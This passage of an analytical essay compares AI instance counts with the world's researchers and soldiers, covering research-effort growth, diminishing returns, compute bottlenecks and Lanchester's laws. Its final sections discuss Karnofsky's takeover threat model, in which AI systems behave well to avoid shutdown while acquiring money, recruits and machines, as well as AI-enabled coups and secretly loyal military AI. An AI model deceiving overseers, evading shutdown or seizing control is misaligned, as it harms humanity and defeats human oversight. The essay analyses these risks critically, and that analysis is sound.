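International figures are usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs). A person's FTE for R&D is the hours they spend on R&D divided by the hours a full-time person conventionally works. A lecturer who spends 40% of a full-time job on research counts as 0.4, so ten such lecturers count as four FTEs. The number of people who do some research is therefore larger than the number of FTEs.

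FTEs are the more useful unit here, because the running example's 438 million are also full-time working years.

UNESCO, the UN agency that collects these statistics, counted 7.8 million full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers worldwide in 2013. *How many people in the world do research and development?* calls this "surely an undercount", because the data came only from the G20, about a tenth of all countries. But those countries do most of the world's research, so the others may add fewer researchers than their number suggests. UNESCO's 2021 science report put the figure for 2018 at about 8.9 million. If growth continued at the same rate, there would be just under 11 million today. A round 10 million is accurate enough for a comparison with AI.

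That is about 0.3% of the world's 3.6 billion employed people. In the average OECD country, researchers made up 1.1% of employment in 2024, up from 0.8% in 2015.

### Engineers who don't do research, and the staff of AI companies

American statistics often use a wider category, science and engineering workers, which counts people by occupation. A programmer who maintains a bank's website is counted but may never do any R&D. The OECD points out that the two categories only partly overlap, since some people who work on R&D aren't scientists or engineers by occupation.

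Science and engineering professionals make up 3.7% of employment across OECD countries, and information technology professionals another 3.1%. If the United States matched the combined average of about 7%, it would have around 12 million of these professionals. If it matched the OECD average for researchers, it would have 1.8 million researchers. American shares may differ from these averages, so the totals are illustrations, but they show that the wider category is about six times as large as researchers alone.

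Neither category helps much in estimating how fast AI will improve. The Frascati Manual sorts research into six broad fields, such as natural sciences and engineering, and none of them is AI. Epoch AI instead added up the employees of the frontier AI companies in 2025 and got roughly 10,000. That figure overstates the number of researchers because it includes lawyers and sales staff. It also understates the number of employees today, since Anthropic alone now has more than 3,500.

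| Comparison class | Approximate size | Instances per person or FTE | Hours ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World's researchers | 10 million FTEs | 10 | 44 |
| US scientists, engineers and IT professionals | 12 million people | 8 | 37 |
| US researchers | 1.8 million FTEs | 56 | 240 |
| Staff of frontier AI companies in 2025 | 10,000 people | 10,000 | 44,000 |

For the two rows in FTEs, the true headcount ratio is lower than the third column, because more people than that share the research.

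Only the first row compares a worldwide count with a worldwide group. The last row would require every owner of AI chips to hand them over to a few companies. More realistically, the companies might use 1% of the instances, or 1 million, for their own research. They would then have 100 instances per employee, which could work about 440 times as many hours as the employees do.

All these ratios also assume that the instances only do research. If a tenth of the 100 million did research and the rest answered emails and wrote software for customers, the hours ratio for the world's researchers would be 4.4.

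### Seven million digital workers again

Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers, equivalent to about 10 million FTEs over a year, do a fraction of 1% as much work as the world's workforce. But they do about as much as all the world's researchers, and a thousand times as much as the staff of the frontier companies.

The comparison with researchers matters because of a more extreme scenario that Epoch AI describes, in which the digital workers concentrate on AI research. Their work would speed up AI progress, which would increase the number of digital researchers and speed up progress further.

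A thousand times the frontier companies' working hours isn't a thousand times their research, however, if AI can't do some essential part of it.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on the growth of research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument depends more on growth rates than on the number of AI researchers at any one time.

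AI research effort can be defined as the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. Companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by about 90% a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AIs doing research grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

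AI's rapid growth hardly affects total effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows very fast. If each starts the year with one unit of effort, AI ends it with 25 and people with 1.04, so the total rises 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. If their number grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's 10 million human researchers in about 17 months.

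The growth in efficiency is well supported. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, and Epoch AI later estimated a 13-fold fall. The comparison with people is a little unfair, though, because the AI figure includes better hardware and software, while the 4% for people leaves out the better computers and instruments that researchers get each year. Still, better tools would have to make people many times as productive every year to close the gap.

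It is less clear how long such growth could last. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger once AI matches human researchers, and AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year. Over ten years, research effort would still increase ten-million-fold. They calculate that this would produce as much progress as more than 300 years at the current rate.

### The "country of geniuses"

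Dario Amodei also compares AI instances with highly skilled people when he describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", although his main concern is national security. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he presents the country's 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, as part of a thought experiment. In his definition of powerful AI, repeated from an earlier essay, he says only that developers could run "millions of instances".

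The speeds in the essay vary even more. In the definition, the AI takes in information and acts at roughly 10–100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but the country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

Amodei doesn't explain the difference between hundreds and ten, but waiting could account for it. If a tenth of a job is spent waiting for software or the physical world, an AI that does the rest 200 times as fast finishes the whole job only about ten times as fast. Amodei does mention in his definition that response times may limit the AI.

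Fifty million instances running nonstop would work as many hours as 219 million full-time researchers, about 22 times as many as the world has. At ten times human speed, the multiple would be about 220, and at a hundred times, about 2,200. Speed therefore affects the comparison far more than whether the country has 30 million people or 70 million.

Amodei describes the tenfold speed advantage as something the country has in addition to its population of 50 million, so multiplying the 50 million by ten seems closer to what he had in mind than assuming the figure already accounts for speed. If it does already account for speed, the 50 million could represent five million instances working at ten times human speed, and multiplying by ten would count speed twice.

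Not all of the geniuses would do research, either. Amodei imagines that some would develop physical technologies, while others would design software, carry out cyber operations, build relationships or practise statecraft. If they split evenly among these five kinds of work, 10 million would develop physical technologies, about as many as there are researchers in the world today. Counting them as average researchers would understate their contribution if each were better than a Nobel Prize winner.

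### Whether researchers add up

A hundred times as many researchers may not make progress a hundred times as fast. Economists often describe the relationship as

effective research input = N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a number that is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, other things being equal. If it is lower, each additional researcher contributes less, for example because two teams waste effort on making the same discovery. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

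The table below applies the formula to a hundredfold increase and to the running example. The 438 million FTEs would make the world's research workforce about 45 times as large, or the frontier companies' research workforce about 44,000 times as large.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 100 | 32 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 45 times (world) | 45 | 17 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
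| 44,000 times (frontier companies) | 44,000 | 3,000 | 210 | 8.5 |

The value of λ hardly matters for a small increase, but for the frontier companies it determines whether the speed-up is 8.5 or in the thousands.

Most evidence suggests that λ is below 1. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour, the relevant measure for AI researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, interprets the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. However, the average combines estimates of rather different things, since the survey notes that some studies measure research input in dollars and others in full-time-equivalent researchers, and that many measure output by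 counting patents.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for λ. They cite work by the economists Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that around half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from a decline in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession has to recruit less able people. The millionth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so λ could be higher for AI than for people.

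Their conclusion is less sensitive to λ than the table might suggest. Their model also assumes that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Keeping that assumption and the fivefold annual growth of the conservative scenario, and changing only λ, gives roughly these results:

| λ | Years of progress at the current rate, achieved in a decade |
| --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 220 |
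| 0.2 | 60 |

The 280 is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of more than 300. Even at 0.2, progress would be about six times as fast as now, because a ten-million-fold increase in effort outweighs severe diminishing returns. Better objections to the conclusion are that growth would stop early or that the formula leaves out something important.

Estimates from AI companies also imply exponents. Redwood Research guesses that speeding up researchers' labour fivefold would double the pace of AI progress, which implies an exponent of 0.43. Anthropic estimates that the same doubling would take about a fortyfold speedup, which implies 0.19. By October 2026, agents at Anthropic were working up to 19 hours for each hour that research staff worked, and METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Together, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.23.

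None of these measures λ cleanly. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, which would make the exponent for Anthropic's agents too low. Speeding up existing staff also differs from hiring more, because a faster person doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The low exponents probably reflect a shortage of computing power as well as the difficulty of dividing up research.

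### Dividing research among millions of instances

However low λ is, N^λ grows without limit as N rises, so the formula implies that enough researchers could produce any pace of progress. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Engineers have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

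More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two identical car factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce no more knowledge than one team would.

Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the ability to use them all at once. Suppose that, with current methods of organising research, the world could make good use of at most 50 million researchers. Adding 40 million FTEs of AI work to the 10 million human researchers would reach that limit, and the remaining 398 million FTEs in the running example would contribute nothing until the methods improved.

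In AI research too, some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. A company also couldn't replace thinking with testing every possible model. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

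Copies of one model may also approach problems too similarly. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. A million instances with the same blind spots could all miss the same idea, and the headcount would then greatly overstate the variety of approaches.

In other ways, instances should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new employee takes months to learn how a laboratory works, whereas a new instance can start with the same model and background information as the others. Instances can also share code and experiment logs directly, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He also thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more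 diverse than human ones.

Even a higher limit could slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Whether it does depends on how quickly the limit rises. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion is unaffected. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. In the least favourable case, automating research may raise the rate of progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

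Trammell doesn't estimate where the limit is, and says hardly anyone has studied it. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger constraint. One way to find the limit would be to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until somebody does this, nobody can confidently convert an hours ratio of 44 into a speed-up.

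### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an economic model in which labour and computing power are both necessary and can only partly replace each other. On one assumption about how easily one can replace the other, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make AI software progress only about 30 times faster if computing power stayed the same.

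Reaching that figure would take infinitely many researchers. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the model, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress only about sixfold, though that would still fit a year's progress into two months. These results depend heavily on how easily careful thought can replace experiments, and nobody has observed what happens when labour increases a hundredfold and computing power doesn't.

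AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on the same chips that experiments need, so adding more of them makes the shortage worse. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025, with the rest available for training and experiments. If a company doubled its AI researchers without buying chips or making the models more efficient, it would have to take computing power from customers or from experiments.

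Research also includes work that AI can't yet do. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for the case in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing power is unlimited:

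maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, and σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to 0, tasks can't replace each other, and the limit is the same as for houses that need both architects and bricklayers.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Limit with σ close to 0 | Limit with σ = 0.5 |
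| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Research capacity also can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which in the running example is 45 times that of today's researchers. If AI could do half of all research tasks and σ were 0.5, capacity would be at most 4 times today's, and most of the 100 million instances would add very little. If AI could do 90% of tasks with the same σ, that limit would rise to 100 times, more than the combined labour could reach, so the number of instances would matter much more.

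This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument if AI's abilities stop improving. The 25-fold annual growth is in the number of AI copies of a given ability that companies could run, and running more copies doesn't raise the share of tasks that AI can do. Their argument requires AI to become capable of nearly all research tasks as well as cheap to run, which they expect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments will slow progress, but reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials continue at their usual pace. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put enormous effort into choosing the most informative experiments. To allow for these obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their estimate of the increase in effort needed for a century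 of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their reply is strongest for research done entirely on computers. An extra million AI researchers could help choose the best drug for a five-year trial, but they couldn't shorten the trial.

### Faster or better researchers

Developers could run fewer copies at higher speed, or fewer but more capable copies, instead of using all their computing power to run as many as possible.

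Making researchers faster avoids some of the problems of adding more of them. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make research about 3.2 times as fast. Researchers who work ten times as fast could make it up to ten times as fast, because each can use the result of one step before starting the next and nobody has to coordinate a larger team. This advantage lasts only while they aren't waiting for experiments, which don't get faster just because the researchers do.

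Ability may matter even more than speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. They also cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with help from four expert advisers. Similarly, one AI instance is often more useful than two less able ones if it has ideas that neither of them would have had.

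The opposite is true of instances that fall short of an expert's standard, as the best models did in Epoch AI's tests on its own work. If an hour of an instance's work were worth a tenth of an average researcher's, the running example's 438 million FTEs would shrink to 44 million. That is still more than four times the number of researchers in the world, but it assumes that the instances' mistakes don't take up too much of the human researchers' time.

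We may learn almost nothing from counting instances of specialised systems. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining these structures experimentally would have taken millions of researcher-years, although a prediction isn't a full substitute for an experiment. AlphaFold can't plan a project or write a paper, so it isn't equivalent to even one researcher, but it has predicted more structures than all the world's structural biologists could have determined by experiment in their lifetimes.

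## Comparing AI instances with soldiers

Workers and researchers are the right comparison for questions about what AI could produce. Karnofsky was asking whether AI systems could defeat humanity, and soldiers seem a better match for that question because few accountants or chemists would fight. His 300 million copies equalled 6% of his figure for the working-age population, but "over 100 times" the US armed forces.

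### How many soldiers there are

The most widely used figures come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. Its recent estimates for individual countries add up to about 20 million people on active duty and 23 million reservists, whom governments can call up in an emergency. China has the largest active force, at about 2 million, followed by India, the United States, North Korea and Russia. These five countries have about a third of the world's active personnel.

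Many countries also have paramilitary forces, such as armed border guards. The IISS table *Country comparisons and defence data* (2018) lists roughly 8 million active paramilitaries. Our World in Data explains that the World Bank adds paramilitaries to the active forces and leaves out reservists, so its total is larger than IISS's figure for active forces alone. The World Bank includes only paramilitaries who could support or replace regular troops, and its data end in 2020.

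Reserves and militias are the hardest to count. Vietnam accounts for 5 million of the 23 million reservists. The 2018 table lists 189,000 active paramilitaries for North Korea, but the country also has a militia of about 5.7 million, the Worker-Peasant Red Guards. Including the militia would increase the world total of paramilitaries by about 70%.

Even American figures differ a little. USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* gives 1.35 million active and 771,200 reserve troops in March 2026. The US Department of War's *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026) estimates 1,302,800 and 765,700 for the 2026 fiscal year. Much of the gap in active troops may be the Coast Guard, which has about 40,000 people. Congress counts it as part of the active forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The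 Department of War's reserve figure covers only the Selected Reserve, which has priority for training and equipment, and leaves out other people the government could recall, mostly former service members.

| Comparison class | People | Headcount ratio for 100 million instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World, active | 20 million | 5 |
| World, active and paramilitary | 28 million | 3.6 |
| World, active and reserve | 43 million | 2.3 |
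| World, all three | 51 million | 2 |
| US, active and Selected Reserve | 2.07 million | 48 |
| US, active | 1.30 million | 77 |

Karnofsky's essay is about a conflict with all of humanity, so the world's armed forces would have been a better comparison than one country's. His 300 million copies are about 15 times the world's active personnel, or 7 times if reservists are included. That is still a large advantage, but the ratio with reservists is about a twentieth of the equivalent American one, which is 145.

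### Who would fight

The argument for counting soldiers is that they already have weapons, training and commanders. A billion farmers could do little to stop a well-armed enemy in the first week of a war.

A country can turn many civilians into soldiers during a long war. IISS counted 204,000 active personnel and 900,000 reservists in Ukraine in 2018. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the IISS figure for Ukraine's active personnel rose to 730,000. If every country expanded its forces by the same factor, the world would have more than 70 million soldiers, and the headcount ratio for the running example would fall from 5 to about 1.4. Governments would also depend on people who make ammunition and repair power lines. The peacetime army is therefore a suitable comparison for a conflict that is over within weeks, but for a war that lasts years, the working-age population is a reasonable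 comparison too.

Dividing instances by soldiers also puts all the AI on one side and all the soldiers on the other. The world's soldiers serve in more than 150 separate forces, some of which train mainly to fight each other, and armies would have their own AI systems. Karnofsky considered whether AI systems belonging to many companies and governments would balance each other. He replied that having many owners wouldn't help if the systems preferred to cooperate against people, because then only the totals on each side would matter. That is correct, but if the systems didn't cooperate in this way, there would be instances on both sides, and the ratio of instances to soldiers would be almost no help in predicting who would win.

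### What soldiers do all day

An AI instance has no body, so it can't hold a trench or search a house. It has more in common with the staff officers, intelligence analysts, supply planners and cyber specialists who work at screens. If it has a drone to operate, a drone operator is a closer match than an infantryman.

A modern military has more of these desk jobs than combat jobs. The table below groups the Bureau of Labor Statistics' February 2024 occupational figures for enlisted US military personnel, excluding the Coast Guard.

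| Type of job | Enlisted personnel | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combat specialties | 148,000 | 14% |
| Technical, administrative, personnel and media work | 269,000 | 26% |
| Repair, transport, construction, health care, policing and other hands-on support | 592,000 | 58% |
| Unspecified | 12,000 | 1% |

Combat specialties make up 29% of enlisted personnel in the Army but 3% in the Navy. Navy personnel in other specialties also take part in combat. A technician who maintains a warship's radar, for example, is in as much danger as the rest of the crew, and the ship can't fight without someone in that job.

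The second row is a rough guide to the work an instance could do. It includes some work an instance couldn't do, such as inspecting food supplies in person, and leaves out the planning that mechanics and combat troops do. The equivalent share is about 43% for officers and 29% (about 370,000 people) for enlisted personnel and officers together.

The Department of War instead classifies personnel by the purpose of their organisation. It classes 33% of active soldiers and 43% of active sailors as "infrastructure", which includes training, health care, central logistics and administration. A clerk in a combat unit can count towards the forces, while an infantryman who teaches recruits can count as infrastructure. The infrastructure share is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI could do.

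If 29% of the world's 20 million active personnel did mostly desk work, that would be about 6 million people. The worldwide share is probably lower than this American figure, since poorer armies have less equipment that needs technicians. With 6 million, the running example would have 17 instances for every person in these jobs, compared with 5 for every soldier. But an army with 17 times as many planners would still have the same number of trucks, mechanics and infantry to carry out the plans, so the higher ratio is less impressive than it looks.

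### Lanchester's laws

In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to calculate how much outnumbering the enemy helps in battle. He came up with two laws for different kinds of fighting.

The linear law applies when each fighter can take on only one opponent at a time, as with swords on a narrow bridge. If the fighters are equally good, both sides lose people at the same rate. When 1,000 soldiers fight 500 to the end, the larger force loses 500 and has 500 left. A side's strength is

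strength = effectiveness of each fighter × number of fighters

The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then gives the enemy more people to hit.

The square law applies when everyone can aim at any enemy, as riflemen can on open ground. The larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which one fighter on each side puts opponents out of action, then

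dA/dt = −*b*B and dB/dt = −*a*A

It follows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays the same throughout the battle. When 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones, the larger force ends with √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866. It loses only 134 soldiers instead of 500. Strength is now

strength = effectiveness of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

Soldiers outnumbered two to one would have to be twice as effective as their opponents to match them under the linear law, and four times as effective under the square law.

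An instance with no weapon has an effectiveness of zero, so unarmed instances add no fighting strength under either law, however many there are. In the running example, 100 million instances outnumber 20 million soldiers five to one. Under the square law, each soldier would need to be 25 times as effective as an instance to match them, but any armed soldier exceeds that if the instances are unarmed.

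Suppose instead that the instances control 1 million armed machines, each as effective as a soldier. The soldiers then outnumber the machines 20 to one. To match the soldiers, each machine would have to be 20 times as effective as a soldier under the linear law, or 400 times under the square law. The remaining 99 million instances might make the machines more effective through better planning, but they wouldn't add any machines. A comparison of fighting strength should therefore count the machines and people that AI controls rather than instances.

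Both laws also leave out most of what happens in a war. They assume that effectiveness never changes, neither side retreats or receives reinforcements, and everyone takes part from the start. The square law also requires each side to find its targets and stop firing at people it has already hit. Soldiers spread out and hide partly because it makes this very difficult.

### Whether the larger army wins

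In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that standard measures of military strength, including the size of the armed forces, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss.

Biddle argues that the way an army uses its forces matters more than its size. Since the First World War, successful armies have used cover, spread out, coordinated infantry with artillery and kept troops in reserve behind the front. In March 1918, Germany had only a slight overall advantage in numbers on the Western Front but broke through the British lines. In July 1944, the British had a much larger advantage in Normandy but failed to break through German defenses prepared in depth.

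The historical record may understate the importance of numbers. A heavily outnumbered country often gives in without a fight, so the wars that happen tend to be ones that both sides thought they could win. Even in Biddle's theory, a larger army benefits from its size if it also fights well.

Biddle's evidence weakens any prediction based on the headcount ratio, but it is only partly reassuring about AI. If skill matters more than numbers, a few thousand instances that plan and coordinate exceptionally well could be more important than 100 million average ones. But the skills he describes also depend on soldiers and junior officers who can move under fire and make decisions on the spot, and better planning at headquarters can't fully replace them.

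### Sailors' hours and soldiers' rotations

The civilian hours factor of 4.38 is based on a 2,000-hour work year, which doesn't fit military life. The Department of War describes its active-duty members as "on call 24 hours a day", and soldiers fight whenever they are attacked, including at night.

The US Navy uses a standard working week to decide how many sailors a ship needs. It raised the standard from 67 to 70 hours while it was reducing crews, according to Navy Times' *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors* (2017). The longer week makes a ship appear to need about 4% fewer sailors for the same work. At 70 hours, one AI instance running nonstop for a week works as many hours as 2.4 sailors at sea (168 ÷ 70), or 4.2 civilians working 40 hours each.

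Actual hours can be longer. The Navy limited workdays to 12 hours after ship collisions in 2017, but ships applied its new fatigue rules inconsistently, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep-deprived sailors* (2021) reports. Working 12 hours every day makes an 84-hour week, which lowers the factor to 2.

Soldiers and sailors can't stay deployed indefinitely. The US military describes rotations by the ratio of time deployed to time at home. In 2007 the Pentagon set goals of 1:2 for active units and 1:5 for reserve units. Under a 1:2 rotation, keeping one person deployed takes three people, because two are at home for each one away. Filling a post at sea around the clock takes 2.4 people on board, and therefore 7.2 in the navy as a whole, or 14.4 with reservists on a 1:5 rotation.

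The figure of 7.2 isn't a ratio of total hours worked, because people at home still work. If sailors work 70 hours a week at sea and 40 at home, they average 50 hours a week over a 1:2 rotation, so one instance works as many hours as about 3.4 sailors.

| What the instances are compared with | Hours factor | People matched by 100 million instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who are all on duty at the same moment | 1 | 100 million |
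| Sailors at sea, working 70 hours a week | 2.4 | 240 million |
| Sailors averaged over a 1:2 rotation | 3.4 | 340 million |
| Active sailors needed to keep posts at sea filled | 7.2 | 720 million |
| Reservists needed to keep the same posts filled | 14.4 | 1.4 billion |

The right factor depends on how long the conflict lasts. An army watching a border for ten years needs replacements for everyone on the border, so the factor of 7.2 is fair for posts that an instance could fill, such as monitoring sensors. In an emergency, a government can cancel leave and send almost everybody at once. During a battle of a few hours, both sides have whoever is there, and the headcount ratio needs no adjustment for working hours.

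AI instances also have the advantage of not getting tired. *Navy Readiness* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed naval officers about their most recent deployment and estimated that 67% had slept five hours a day or less, while only 14% had slept the recommended seven or more. A later GAO review cites a Navy assessment that found an average of 5.25 hours of sleep across the surface fleet. An instance is as alert at the end of a long watch as at the beginning, so an hour of its time may be worth more than an hour of an exhausted sailor's. The hours factor doesn't include this difference.

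### Getting money, people and machines

Karnofsky thought a large number of AIs would be dangerous even without bodies. He expected readers to object that software can't fight, so he asked them to imagine an enormous population of highly skilled people on another planet who wanted to bring down human civilisation and could act only through the internet. He thought we should worry about both groups because they could earn money, recruit people to act for them and operate machines remotely.

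If he is right, the instances are more like a wealthy organisation that could acquire an army than like an army itself. The comparison with soldiers then describes forces the instances might eventually be able to direct, and the zero in Lanchester's formulas is only a starting point. Amodei's "country of geniuses" raises the same issue, because its 50 million members would need people or machines to do anything physical.

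Each of these steps takes time and requires people to cooperate. An instance can design a factory in an afternoon, but people have to approve the site, deliver the materials and pour the concrete. Recruits can change their minds or talk to the police. The longer the process takes, the more chances people have to notice it and respond.

The instances would also depend on electricity and chips that people control. Shutting down the data centres they run on would reduce their number far faster than a battle could reduce an army. Karnofsky accepts that this dependence makes things harder for AI systems but doubts it would be enough to stop them. He expects that a large population of AIs could find somewhere safe to run, and that until then they would mostly behave well and give people little reason to shut them down.

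Another disagreement is about how people would react to warning signs. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover with a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. One reader replied that humanity could unite against a takeover just as quickly, because almost everyone would lose from it, whereas a civil war has supporters on both sides. The reader admitted that humanity has a mixed record of cooperating on global problems.

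Karnofsky's best answer to the objection about time is that people may hand most of the control to AI systems themselves, for ordinary reasons. Companies have an incentive to let AI systems manage money, supervise staff and run robots, and armies have an incentive to let them operate equipment. If people had already done much of this, AI systems that turned against them would have little left to acquire, so it would matter much less that building an army from nothing is slow.

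The number of instances is a weak indicator of military danger unless we also know what they control. One hundred million instances answering customers' emails would outnumber the world's soldiers five to one but control no weapons. A much smaller number with control over weapons, power grids or payments would be a more serious concern. Karnofsky thought that even a world with few AI systems could be at risk, because a system that gained access to enough computing power could make many copies of itself.

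### Soldiers who can refuse

AI could also affect conflicts between people by making soldiers unnecessary. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could help a small group, or even one person, seize power.

So far, anyone who wanted to take over a country by force has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow the orders, and officials have to keep the government running. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops and tanks into Moscow, but commanders balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader could use force without anyone else's consent. Replacing officials with AI systems would weaken another source of resistance.

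In this argument, the danger depends on whether AI lets a leader do without soldiers, not on whether it outnumbers them. An army that used a billion instances for planning and paperwork would still need people to use force, and those people could refuse. Far fewer instances could be more dangerous if they controlled the army's weapons.

The danger of a coup could arise before AI had replaced most of the army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Three battalions of 800 soldiers would be about 0.2% of the US active-duty force. A small automated force could therefore be enough if the rest of the army was confused, divided or too slow to respond. It would be less likely to succeed against an army that was prepared to resist, and a general who replaced the capital's garrison with machines would probably alarm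 other commanders.

Human soldiers are also an unreliable check. Many have obeyed orders to fire on civilians, and some coups succeeded because troops supported them. An AI system that consistently refused illegal orders could make a coup harder, since nobody could threaten its family or promise it a promotion. Davidson and colleagues recommend building military AI systems to follow the law and dividing control over them so that no single person can command them all. Outsiders would need a way to verify that the systems were built this way, because a system secretly loyal to one person could behave perfectly until that person gave an illegal order.
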